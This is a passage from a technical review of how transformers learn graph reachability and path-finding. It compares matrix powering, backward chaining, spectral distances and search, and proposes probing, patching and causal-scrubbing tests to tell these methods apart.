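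The model had six layers, with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. It received the shuffled edges of a 16-node binary tree, the root, and a leaf as the goal, and had to write the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The difficult part is choosing the next node, because the model must work out which branch contains the goal before it writes anything.

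The first layer copies each edge's start node to the token of its end node, and copies the goal to the last token of the input. The head in each later layer finds the edge that ends at the node reached so far and copies that edge's start node to the last token. With edges 1→2, 2→4 and 4→6 and goal 6, the second layer adds node 4, the third adds node 2 and the fourth adds node 1. Five layers remain after the first, so the model can trace back at most five edges from the goal. In matrix terms, it finds the single 1 in the goal's column of A, then of A² and A³, without computing the other columns.

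Linear probes gave evidence for the setup step. When identifying an edge from the token of its end node, a probe had an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. F1 combines the share of detected items that are right with the share of true items detected.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb causally by replacing one head's output with its output on a different tree. They chose trees that shared the node the head was supposed to find, which for the third layer was the node two edges above the goal. If the head passes on only that node's identity, the swap should not reduce performance. The model kept nearly all of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

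This is better evidence than a probe because it tests what the rest of the model uses from the head's output. It rules out reliance on further details of the tree in that output, such as other entries of a matrix power. However, a head with no influence on the answer would also pass this test, so the result has to be read alongside the attention patterns, which show the heads moving up the tree.

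For goals more than five edges away, the model also climbs from other nodes at spare tokens, such as commas, and joins the partial paths at the last token, which is a form of path merging. A probe could read the partial paths from the spare tokens after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 93%. Patching these tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a clear effect on longer ones. The model therefore takes single steps to reach nearby goals and combines partial paths only for more distant ones.

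The model also has a fallback. In the last two layers, each edge that does not start at the current node lowers the score of its end node and raises the score of its start node. This lowers the scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree, while the changes roughly cancel for most other nodes. The current node's children avoid the decrease because their incoming edges start at the current node, so those with children of their own gain score overall. The fallback therefore favours branches that continue, without checking where they lead. Like the degree heuristic, it relies on counting edges.

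The detailed analysis covered only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, although training used every order. Trees also avoid the main difficulty of general graphs, which is that a node can have several parents. A climb from the goal then has to follow all of them, making it a frontier search in reverse.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to find the path from goal to root if it writes down each step. To give the path from root to goal, the model first writes the goal-to-root path and then reverses it.

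### Spectral distances between edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) found no sign of a step-by-step search in their transformers. They trained two-layer causal models on about a million examples to write shortest paths in connected undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The models were 99.42% accurate on graphs absent from the training data. One-layer models couldn't learn the task.

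In the second layer, some heads attended to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target, so the model might be comparing the two groups. To find out what it compares, Cohen and colleagues measured the distances between the vectors that the first layer produced for the edges, then compared them with distances from spectral graph theory.

That calculation begins with the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the edges share an endpoint. If A is now the line graph's adjacency matrix and D has its node degrees on the diagonal, the normalised Laplacian is

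$$\bar L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}.$$

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues give neighbouring edges similar values, so they can serve as coordinates.

For models with one, two and four heads, the two sets of distances had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 using four eigenvectors. With eight heads, the best value was 0.83. These comparisons average over 100 renumberings and reorderings of each graph. Averaging helps because the causal mask prevents an early edge token from receiving information about later edges, so the vectors from a single run can't match the spectral coordinates exactly.

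Cohen and colleagues turned the observation into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it takes the edges at the current node, finds the one whose coordinates are closest to those of any edge at the target, and follows it. In the chain 1–2–3–4–5, the line graph is a chain of four, and its first useful eigenvector is:

| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.58 |

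On the way from node 1 to node 5, the algorithm compares edges 1–2 and 2–3 at node 2. Edge 2–3 is closer to edge 4–5 (0.99, versus 1.15 for edge 1–2), so the algorithm moves to node 3. There, edge 3–4 is 0.17 away from edge 4–5, and it continues to node 4 and then node 5.

The algorithm's accuracy on the test set was 99.32%, almost the same as the model's. This is a best case, because Cohen and colleagues used the correct answers to set the number of eigenvectors. One was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and for the others they added more until the algorithm found the shortest path. A model has to compute its coordinates without the answer. Similar accuracy also doesn't imply the same method, and the paper doesn't report whether the algorithm and the model fail on the same graphs.

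Two further results are consistent with the spectral account but don't rule out other methods. The model's difficult cases usually had many paths only slightly longer than the shortest, and approximate distances would cause mistakes there. For graphs with up to 45 edges, a hidden state of 64 numbers was wide enough but one of 32 was not, as Cohen and colleagues had predicted from the size of the Laplacian. However, any method that keeps all the edges distinct might need a similar width. The paper includes no causal test, such as moving one edge's vector closer to the target and checking whether the model then follows that edge.

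The success of two-layer models doesn't rule out matrix powering either. The longest possible distance in a ten-node graph is nine edges, which is also the longest distance the two-layer disentangled transformer can handle. But that transformer receives the adjacency matrix as input, while Cohen and colleagues' model has to construct the graph from a list of edges, so powering in two layers is less plausible for it.

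### Why eigenvectors resemble matrix powers

Eigenvectors of a matrix contain everything needed to compute its powers. If a symmetric matrix S has eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1 at right angles to one another, then

$$S^k = \sum_i \sigma_i^k\, v_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Raising S to a power leaves the eigenvectors alone and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The largest eigenvalues soon dominate.

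For the chain, let $S = I - \tfrac12\bar L$. It has the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian, and up to a rescaling by degrees, its powers describe a random walk on the line graph in which the walker stays put half the time. The eigenvalues of S are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and those of S⁸ are 1, 0.10, 0.000015 and 0. The eigenvector for 1 depends only on degrees, so nearly all the remaining information in S⁸ is in the eigenvector for 0.75, shown in the table above. This explains why a model that multiplies repeatedly and a model that uses spectral coordinates can produce similar distances.

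The procedures still differ. Powering would compute S², S⁴ and S⁸ in turn and then check whether an entry is positive. Spectral Line Navigation skips these products and uses coordinates from a few eigenvectors to choose the smallest distance. Dropping the other eigenvectors also removes the exact zeros that mark unreachable pairs in a matrix power, so a positive number no longer proves that a path exists.

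A model could also use spectral coordinates to decide connectivity, because the Laplacian has one eigenvector with eigenvalue zero for each component, and together these eigenvectors identify the components exactly. But Cohen and colleagues trained only on connected graphs, where the answer to a connectivity question is always yes. Their results concern how a model chooses a route and don't show whether it would recognise that no route exists.

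The link to eigenvectors also weakens when edges have a direction. In a directed graph without cycles, no walk can continue forever, so some power of A is the zero matrix. Every eigenvalue of A is therefore zero, and the eigenvalues contain no information about which nodes can reach which. A model could still navigate such a graph using learned distances. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier model that did this with node embeddings, though with no known connection to the Laplacian.

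## Standard causal transformers and large language models

A language model usually receives a graph as text, reading a list of edges from left to right before answering a question about two nodes. The clearest evidence of matrix powering comes from models that worked under easier conditions.

### Small models that read a list of edges

Altabaa and colleagues trained small causal transformers under conditions close to a language model's. Each graph had n nodes and n directed edges. The input gave three tokens per edge, a marker and two node names, followed by the two nodes the question was about. The answer was yes for half of the questions. For each graph size from 8 to 256 nodes, they trained models on sets of 256 to 65,536 examples, using five random seeds for each combination.

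No run learned reachability, even with eight nodes. The threshold for success amounts to 95% correct answers on a yes/no task, so a model that had learned the degree heuristic and got 80% right would also count as a failure.

Lack of depth probably didn't cause the failure. Distances in an eight-node graph are at most seven, so three squarings are enough, and the models had four layers. They also failed to look up a single edge, which is part of deciding reachability because the two nodes in a question may be joined directly.

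With a label on every edge and up to 16,384 training examples, the models solved the lookup at every graph size except 128 nodes, where the best seed narrowly missed the threshold. But this version also moved the question in front of the edges. A causal model can then compare each edge with the question as it processes the edge, which it can't do when the question comes last. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the extra labels from that of the new order. There was no equivalent experiment for reachability.

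The next table compares this setup with the one in which Ye and colleagues trained standard transformers on all pairs.

| | One question about a list of edges | All pairs from a matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Input | three tokens per edge | one token per node, holding its row of A |
| Attention | softmax, causal mask | ReLU, no mask |
| Layers | 4 | 2 |
| Answers corrected per example | 1 | 400 (for 20 nodes) |
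| Distinct training examples | at most 65,536 | about a billion |

The all-pairs models had about six million times as many distinct labels, calculated by multiplying the last two rows. Saparov and colleagues' search models fall in between. They read a list of edges and learned from one answer per example, yet they succeeded after 883 million examples, so neither the list nor the single answer prevents learning.

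The causal mask doesn't seem decisive either. In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained models on graphs of 8 to 32 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 256. Removing the mask made little difference on most of the single-answer tasks, which included reachability. But these runs used only 8,192 examples, so they can't show what the mask would do with much more data.

The most likely obstacle is the amount of training. Every run in the main experiment stopped after 2,048 steps, however many distinct examples it had. Abbe and colleagues' model needed about that many steps to pass 80% accuracy, and it apparently used a shortcut to get there.

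A task without graphs supports the same conclusion. Altabaa and colleagues used the chained-lookup task of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, whose six-layer models had learned to follow 16 lookups in a row. Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer models learned two lookups only in sequences of eight symbols, and never learned three. Having two fewer layers hardly explains so large a gap. The negative results on reachability are therefore good evidence that a model won't learn the algorithm from a list of edges in a modest training run, but weak evidence about what it would learn in a longer one.

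### Pretrained models answering at once

Large language models have had far more training, though mostly on other tasks. Altabaa and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning disabled, so they had to answer without writing intermediate steps. Each prompt contained three solved examples. At 128 nodes, at least one model could reliably tell whether an edge was in the list, but none reached the threshold for directed or undirected reachability. The difficulty for these models seems to be combining edges rather than finding them.

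Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, also found that without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy on directed graphs of 5 to 101 nodes soon fell to the level of guessing as the graphs grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy did the same at its smallest reasoning budget.

Neither experiment controlled how far apart the nodes were. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) controlled this distance by using star graphs with 2 to 10 branches. Given the tip of one branch, the model had to name that branch's first node immediately. Each training run used a single branch length, so the model couldn't learn short searches first and build on them. A length counted as learned if the model clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a lenient standard.

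An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned branches of three edges and failed at four. More layers, more heads and wider hidden states didn't help. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B also stopped at three, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five edges. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, reached five without examples in the prompt and seven with them.

These limits provide no evidence of repeated squaring, which would cover eight edges in three rounds. They don't rule it out, because the limits may come from training. Models trained on branches of six, seven or eight edges never did better than guessing, but the best models trained on shorter branches beat guessing at up to eight edges, so they could carry out a longer search than training on that length could teach them.

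When a fine-tuned model failed on longer branches, it often named a node on the correct branch that was too far from the centre. Such nodes made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. We would expect this from a model that starts at the tip, looks up one parent after another and runs out of steps. A model that had computed matrix powers too low to connect the tip to any of the centre's neighbours would more naturally guess among those neighbours.

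When the small transformer succeeded on graphs with three or more branches, its attention also concentrated on the correct branch. Xu and colleagues did not examine attention in the large models. Errors on the correct branch were less common in the more capable large models, which may combine several methods.

### Written reasoning as a search

Large language models do better with reasoning enabled. GPT-5 at medium effort solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks up to size 128. Reachability isn't among the exceptions they list, which implies at least 95% correct answers on both versions of that task. In Tomlinson and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every reasoning level, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

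Success of this kind is weak evidence of matrix powering, because writing out intermediate steps breaks the problem into easier ones. To find out whether node 1 reaches node 5 in the directed chain 1→2→3→4→5, a model can look up the edge from 1 and write "2", then look up the edge from 2 and write "3", and so on. The best pretrained models can do each lookup in a single pass. If the graph branches, the model can write out a depth-first search, still without needing to know what any node other than the starting one can reach.

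The visible reasoning fits this account. When Tomlinson and colleagues disabled GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to think step by step, it often wrote out a graph search. Reasoning limited to 50 or 100 words closed only part of the accuracy gap, but accuracy was nearly perfect with 200 words, even on graphs with 101 nodes.

They also prove a lower bound for an idealised language model in which, for each token produced, only a fixed amount of information can pass from any earlier part of the text to the rest. In the worst case, the number of reasoning tokens this model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of edges. The bound doesn't apply directly to real transformers, whose capacity per token isn't fixed in this way, but it is consistent with the growth in GPT-5.2's token counts.

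None of this rules out matrix powering within the individual steps, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. Detecting it would require studying the forward passes that produce the moves.

Even with reasoning, models can fail on long paths. Tran and Saparov (*GraphNIAH*, 2026) built graphs from real citations between scientific papers and asked models whether one paper was connected to another. They scattered the papers' reference lists through prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, most of which were other material. Every graph had at least two separate components of equal size. Wrong branches led away from both ends of the correct path and were as long as the path itself. The table gives the percentage of correct yes/no answers at low reasoning effort for six of the eight models. The distances are for connected pairs, and the unconnected pairs came from graphs built to the same dimensions.

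| Model | 3 edges | 7 edges | 15 edges | 31 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 96 | 58 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 100 | 85 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 82 | 68 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 89 | 68 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94 | 71 | 50 | 51 |

Each column is based on only 28 to 43 questions, so small differences mean little, but the overall decline is clear. It resembles the distance limit of the disentangled transformer, though the cause is probably different. At 15 or more edges, the GPT and Qwen models answered "no" to almost every question, as if they had stopped searching.

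A multiple-choice version supports this explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna picked the one reachable paper out of four in 68% of cases. When Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was never correct, its accuracy fell to 14% and it wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. The accuracy of a model that reasons in writing can therefore drop with distance because the model stops searching too soon, so the curve doesn't measure its capacity.

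More effort didn't reliably help. Across all the tasks, including one that asked for the number of reachable papers, Luna improved from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort, but two other models showed no consistent gain.

### The order of intermediate answers

Another way to study a single pass is to check which layers the intermediate results appear in. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions that chain two to four facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the author of this book was born?" If a model works hop by hop, the author should become readable in an earlier layer than the country, and the country in an earlier layer than the capital.

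They studied GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B with Patchscopes, a method that copies a token's hidden state at a given layer into a different prompt, which gets the model to describe what that state represents. If the description names an entity, the entity counts as readable at that layer.

The intermediate entities and the answer became readable in the expected order for two-hop questions, but not for longer ones. For four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the answer became readable at the last token in layer 4.2 on average, followed by the third entity at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. At the token that names the subject of the question, the first entity became readable at layer 5.6, later than the answer at the last token.

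This order fits repeated squaring no better than it fits a hop-by-hop search. Squaring would join the first two hops, separately join the last two, and then combine the results, so the second entity should appear before the answer, and the third need not appear at all. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the model retrieves likely answers directly from the wording of the question, and that later layers select among them.

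An answer that can be read from early layers may also have little effect on the output. Replacing early activations at the last few tokens with corrupted ones made GPT-J much less likely to give the right answer, but the effect on Llama was far weaker. Readings from early layers are also noisy, although the reversed order in Llama's four-hop questions remained after two kinds of filtering.

The results are evidence against a general assumption that language models resolve chained facts one layer at a time. They are weaker evidence about reachability, because the facts are stored in the weights and the question names the relation to follow at each step. A model may have learned to associate the question with its answer, which it cannot do for a new graph with arbitrary node names. In Kohli and colleagues' looped models, which had to combine facts they had never used in such questions, the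 intermediate entity did appear before the answer.

### Has anyone looked for matrix powers?

No published study appears to have tested whether a large language model computes powers of the adjacency matrix for a graph in its prompt. Among the closest work on internal mechanisms, *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) traces how such models process graphs and describes two processes, merging information across tokens and memorising structures. Merging could be part of matrix powering, path merging or a plain search, so this description alone doesn't show which algorithm the models use.

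Outside researchers can't run such a test on GPT or Gemini models because they have no access to the hidden states. Qwen's weights are public, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solves star graphs with branches of five edges in one pass, so it would be a natural model to test. Star graphs would be a poor test, though, because tracing a branch back from its tip gives the same nodes as the powers of A. A useful test would need graphs on which the two methods produce different intermediate results.

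## A test procedure that separates matrix powering from its rivals

On many graphs, a model that multiplies matrices and a model that searches outwards from one node give the same answers. A test needs a case where the two methods differ, either in the answer or in what the hidden states contain before it. The table lists such tests in order. The first three need only the model's answers, and the others need access to its hidden states. "Proposal" marks a step that no published study appears to have carried out on a reachability model.

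| Step | What the experimenter does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Distance curve | Plots accuracy against distance and counts false connections separately | Ye and colleagues plotted the curve; the separate count is a proposal |
| Unfamiliar graphs | Tests new structures and renumbered nodes | Ye and colleagues did both |
| Matched graphs | Varies connectivity, walk counts or one bridging edge while controlling for degrees | Abbe and colleagues trained models on cycles; the rest is a proposal |
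| Probes | Tries to read the expected power of A after each layer | Sesodia and colleagues probed for single nodes on a walk; probing for powers is a proposal |
| Patching | Swaps one node's hidden state and predicts which answers flip | Sesodia and colleagues swapped half-finished walks; the version with one changed edge is a proposal |
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps many hidden states at once, in every way the hypothesis allows | Proposal (others have used it on different tasks) |
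| Calibration | Runs the tests on models with known algorithms | Proposal (others have built such models for different tasks) |

### What each method predicts

The next table describes each method in its pure form. A trained model may mix several of them.

| Method | Reach | Role of degrees | Effect of extra walks | Intermediate results for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubing the matrix | triples per layer | none | higher scores | all nodes |
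| Boolean squaring | doubles per squaring | none | none | all nodes |
| Multiplying by A once per layer | one edge per layer | none | higher scores | all nodes |
| Path merging | at most doubles, or triples with several sources | none | none | all nodes, in theory |
| Frontier search | one edge per step | little | often higher weights | the start node |
| Backward chaining | one edge per layer | none | none | the goal node |
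| Spectral distances | no fixed limit | some | shorter distances | all nodes or edges |
| Degree heuristic | no fixed limit | decides the answer | none beyond degrees | each node's own degree |
| Memorised answers | fails on new graphs | none | none | no nodes |

A reach that doubles or triples is evidence against methods that advance one edge at a time. Intermediate results for nodes the question doesn't mention are evidence against a search from a single node. Walk counts are weaker evidence, because a model can compute a matrix power and then turn every positive entry into a 1, which erases the counts. Path merging is the hardest rival to rule out, because it leads to the same predictions as squaring except where paths branch.

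### How far one layer can reach

In *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026) contradict the first row of the table. They claim that each layer extends a node's reach by at most one edge, "even under global attention", where every node can attend to every other. If so, the number of layers would have to grow in proportion to distance.

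The claim holds for masked attention, which their own model, RASA, uses. Under the mask, a node can attend only to itself and its neighbours. If each node in a chain starts with only its own name, node 1 can hold the name of node 2 after one masked layer, that of node 3 after two layers, and that of node 4 after three. No choice of weights can speed this up, because node 1 receives information only from itself and node 2.

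The claim fails without the mask. The first layer still reaches only one edge, provided that the model receives the edges in some other way, such as a bonus to the attention score of each joined pair. But after that layer, nodes 1 and 3 both hold the name of node 2, so the second layer can match them on that name. From then on, the reach triples with each layer, as in the disentangled transformer, which is one layer ahead because its input already contains each node's row of A.

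The formal proof also has a gap. It relies on connectivity being outside TC⁰, which would mean no fixed number of layers is enough for every distance k, but not that the number must grow in proportion to k. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only about log k squarings.

The paper's experiments are better evidence about training than about how reach grows with depth. On three-hop questions from MetaQA, a benchmark about films, masking raised accuracy from 12.9% to 85.4%. But a model can answer these questions with three layers that advance one edge each, so the results don't show whether reach grows faster than that. Graphormer, which has no mask but receives extra information about each node's position in the graph, scored 93.3%.

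A mask would make a good control for the tests below. If each node starts with its row of A, a two-layer model can connect nodes up to three edges apart with the mask and up to nine without it. An experimenter could train both versions on the same graphs and check that the tests distinguish them.

### Accuracy by distance

The distance curve shows only missed connections, so the experimenter should also match each connected pair with an unconnected pair whose nodes have the same degrees, and report the error rates for both kinds of pair.

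The limit of a single model can also mislead, because a model that reads a list of edges may use a layer or two to assemble the rows of A, which lowers its limit without changing its method. Comparing models of different depths avoids this problem. With each added layer, the limit should triple if each layer cubes the matrix, double if each layer squares it, and rise by one if each layer advances by one edge.

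The models should share a training set, since otherwise each model's limit might only reflect the longest distance in its training data. However, graphs suited to the deepest model will exceed the capacity of the shallower ones and may lead them to learn the degree heuristic. Counting false connections would show whether this had happened.

A simpler check is to renumber the nodes. The model should give the same answer for each pair of nodes after renumbering, and if the graph is given as a text prompt, shuffling the list of edges shouldn't change the answers either. A failure suggests that the model uses a rule tied to particular names or positions, but passing is equally consistent with matrix powering and the degree heuristic.

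### A six-cycle against two triangles

To separate degrees from connectivity, the experimenter needs graphs with the same degrees and different components. The smallest such pair in which every node has two neighbours is a cycle of six nodes and a pair of triangles. Number the cycle 1 to 6 in order, and let the triangles be 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. With self-loops, node 1 has these rows:

| Power | Six-cycle | Two triangles |
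|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A² | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| A³ | 7, 6, 3, 2, 3, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0 |

The rows add up to 3, 9 and 27 in both graphs, so counting the walks that start at a node helps no more than counting its edges. The refined versions of degree in the J part of the weights are useless for the same reason. A pure degree rule must give the same output for every pair of different nodes in both graphs. If that output is always yes, the rule is right on every entry for the cycle but wrong on 18 of the 36 entries for the triangles.

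The positive entries do separate the graphs. In node 1's row, A² for the cycle still has a zero for node 4, which is opposite node 1. In A³, all six entries in that row are positive for the cycle, but only three are for the triangles. One layer of the disentangled transformer with identity weights is therefore enough to answer correctly for both graphs.

In Yang and colleagues' looped block, with γ = 1, opposite nodes of the cycle score 0.10 after one loop and 0.74 after two. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer after the first loop is "no" even though the score is already above zero. The experimenter should therefore record raw scores as well as yes/no answers.

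There are only 60 ways to number a six-cycle and 10 ways to number two triangles, so a model trained on six-node graphs may have memorised them all. Larger cycles avoid this. For a two-layer model, a cycle of 18 nodes and two cycles of nine are both within capacity, and the 18-cycle alone has about 180 trillion numberings.

A cycle of 20 nodes gives an even sharper prediction. Its opposite nodes are ten edges apart, one more than two layers of cubing can reach, so a two-layer model should miss exactly those ten pairs out of 190. A method that doubled its reach to four edges would miss 110 pairs, and one that advanced edge by edge to a distance of three would miss 130. The two-layer model should also get every pair right on two cycles of ten nodes, where connected nodes are at most five edges apart.

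### Walk counts and bridging edges

The number of walks can vary while distances and degrees stay fixed. One suitable graph is the Petersen graph, which has ten nodes with three neighbours each. Any two non-adjacent nodes in it share exactly one neighbour.

The matching graph has two components. One has six nodes in two groups of three, with an edge between every two nodes from different groups. The other has four nodes, all joined to one another. This graph also has ten nodes with three neighbours each. But any two nodes that are two edges apart belong to the same group of three, so they share three neighbours instead of one.

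For a pair two edges apart, the entry of A² is thus 1 in the Petersen graph and 3 in the other graph. With identity weights, the one-layer disentangled transformer gives these pairs scores of 0.6 and 1.2, whereas a Boolean method would treat them alike. A trained model whose scores differ in this way probably adds up walks, although a frontier search with unequal weights could produce the same difference.

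Walk counts may matter most near the longest distances a model can handle, where scores are lowest. A ten-node chain has a single nine-step walk between its ends. Replacing each node with two nodes, and joining both to each of the next two, keeps nodes at opposite ends nine edges apart but connects them by 256 nine-step walks. A model that adds up walks should make fewer mistakes on the second graph. This comparison is less clean than the previous one because the degrees rise too.

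The test for a bridging edge joins the two triangles with an edge between nodes 3 and 4. All six nodes are then connected, and no two are more than three edges apart. Removing edge 3–4 should change the answer for all nine pairs that have one node in each triangle. Removing edge 1–2 should change no answers, because node 3 still connects nodes 1 and 2.

Removing either edge lowers two degrees by one. Counting self-loops, the product of the degrees of nodes 1 and 6 is 9 in the joined graph. It stays at 9 without the bridge but falls to 6 without the edge 1–2. A degree rule therefore reacts to the wrong edge, so the test is informative even if only the model's scores change and its yes/no answer stays the same.

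With enough layers, a frontier search would also pass the cycle and bridge tests, so distinguishing it from matrix powering requires examining the model's internal computation.

### Probing for a different power at each layer

In a disentangled transformer, the energy share of the weights offers a rough first check. A standard transformer has no equally direct measure, so the next step is to probe its hidden states. If a model cubes its matrix at every layer, the state of node i after layer ℓ should determine the target

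$$T_\ell(i,j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(i,j)\le 3^\ell\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where d(i, j) is the distance between the nodes. The limit is three edges after the first layer and nine after the second. Training a separate probe for every limit from 1 to 9 avoids building the expected result into the test. The largest readable limits should be 3 and 9 under cubing, 2 and 4 under doubling, and 2 and 3 under a method that advances edge by edge.

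The probe should see only node i's token. A powerful probe that saw every token could collect the rows of A and multiply them itself. Node i's row lists only its neighbours, so information about more distant nodes has to come from the model's layers, except for what the probe can predict from degrees.

Most pairs in a random graph are easy, because the two nodes are neighbours or one of them has no edges. For the first layer, the experimenter should therefore score the probe only on pairs two or three edges apart and on comparable pairs that are farther apart or unconnected.

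A high score may partly reflect what the probe itself learned, rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this problem for language. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

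They tested probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A neural network with one small hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy, which matters for a test that compares layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were more selective.

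Copying this control directly would not work for reachability. The natural equivalent would assign a fixed random label to each pair of node numbers, and because each node's token contains its own number, even a linear probe could memorise every label. Selectivity would then be zero or less, whatever the model had computed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best model for a control task in the original method is a pure memoriser.

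Sesodia and colleagues shuffled the labels instead. This breaks every link between state and label, so even a very powerful probe should do badly on new prompts. Their control probes never exceeded 19% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Shuffling guards against leaks between training and test data, but not against a probe that computes the answer itself.

A partial shuffle suits the graph problem better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles labels only among states from the same position. The control probe can still use position to predict success. In the main analysis, all 50 real probes beat this control.

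For reachability, the experimenter could shuffle labels only among pairs whose nodes have the same two degrees. The control probe could then learn whatever degrees predict about distance, and only the excess over its accuracy would count as evidence for powering. Two further controls are cheap:

- Train a classifier on nothing but the two degrees and the graph's total number of edges.
- Take the probe trained on random graphs and test it on cycles, where degrees carry no information.

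The test also needs an untrained copy of the network as a control, because attention with random weights still mixes the nodes' rows. Sesodia and colleagues' probes stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance on an untrained looped model, but that model read a list of edges. Probes might score higher on an untrained model that receives the matrix directly, so the earlier result can't replace a new control.

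### Patching one node's state

Even a well-controlled probe may find information that the model never uses, so the next test is to change one intermediate result and predict which answers should flip.

Suppose a two-layer model with identity weights is given a graph of two chains, 1–2–…–10 and 11–12–…–20. After the first layer, each node's row has positive entries for the nodes up to three edges away, so node 1's row covers nodes 1 to 4 and node 7's row covers nodes 4 to 10. In the second layer, node 1 attends to node 7 because both rows include node 4, and this adds an entry for node 10 to node 1's row.

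No other node can supply this link, because the rows of nodes 2 to 6 don't reach node 10 and the rows of nodes 8 to 10 don't overlap with node 1's.

The donor graph is the original graph without the edge between nodes 9 and 10. The experimenter runs the model on the donor graph and copies node 7's state after the first layer into the run on the original graph. Node 7 has the same neighbours and the same degree in both graphs. In the idealised model, its two states differ only in the A³ entry for node 10, which is positive in the original and zero in the donor.

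Of the 400 answers, only the one in row 1, column 10 should flip. The answer in row 10, column 1 should stay yes, because node 10 receives node 1 via node 4, whose state has not changed. The output table therefore becomes asymmetric even though the graph is undirected, a result few other methods would produce.

If the first layer had advanced by only one edge, node 7's state would contain no information about node 10, and the patch would have no effect. The patch would also have no effect if the model used the degree heuristic. If it used spectral coordinates, the missing edge might shift node 7's position and change many scores slightly. As a control, the experimenter can instead use a donor that lacks the edge between nodes 3 and 4. This edge is too far from node 7 to affect its state after one layer, so the patch should change nothing.

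A trained standard transformer won't follow the prediction so exactly, because it normalises its hidden states and may compute the same answer in several ways. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test under many renumberings and compare the score in the predicted cell with the scores in the other 399. An untrained network is again a useful control. When Sesodia and colleagues patched an untrained network, it gave neither the donor's answer nor its original answer.

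This design uses the algorithm to make a specific prediction before the experimenter examines the model. It complements the reconstruction method in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, which doesn't start by assuming an algorithm. A natural first model to test would be the standard transformer that Ye and colleagues trained on graphs of limited diameter, because it already solves pairs of ten-node chains.

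### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test many consequences of a hypothesis at once, whereas a single patch tests only one. The experimenter writes the supposed algorithm as a diagram of steps and matches each step with a part of the model. Working back from the output, a program replaces each part's activation with one from a randomly chosen input that gives the matching step the same value. Parts that don't matter under the hypothesis get activations from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

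For the two chains, the hypothesis could be that node 7's state after the first layer represents the set of nodes within three edges of it, nodes 4 to 10. A donor is then any graph in which the same nodes are within three edges of node 7. In one such graph, node 7 has an edge to each of the other six, so its degree and walk counts are quite different. The experimenter replaces every node's state in this way, each from its own donor.

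Identity weights leave all the yes/no answers unchanged, because whether an entry in the second layer is positive depends only on which nodes each row includes. A model that used degrees would probably make many errors.

Passing one such test is not enough, because a vague hypothesis can pass too easily. If the hypothesis is that each state represents the entire graph, the only possible donor is the same graph, and nothing changes. The experimenter should therefore compare several versions:

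| What each state represents | Expected result if the first layer cubes A |
|---|---|
| The entire graph | Nothing changes |
| The nodes within three edges and the number of walks to each | Answers stay the same |
| The nodes within three edges | Answers stay the same, but scores change |
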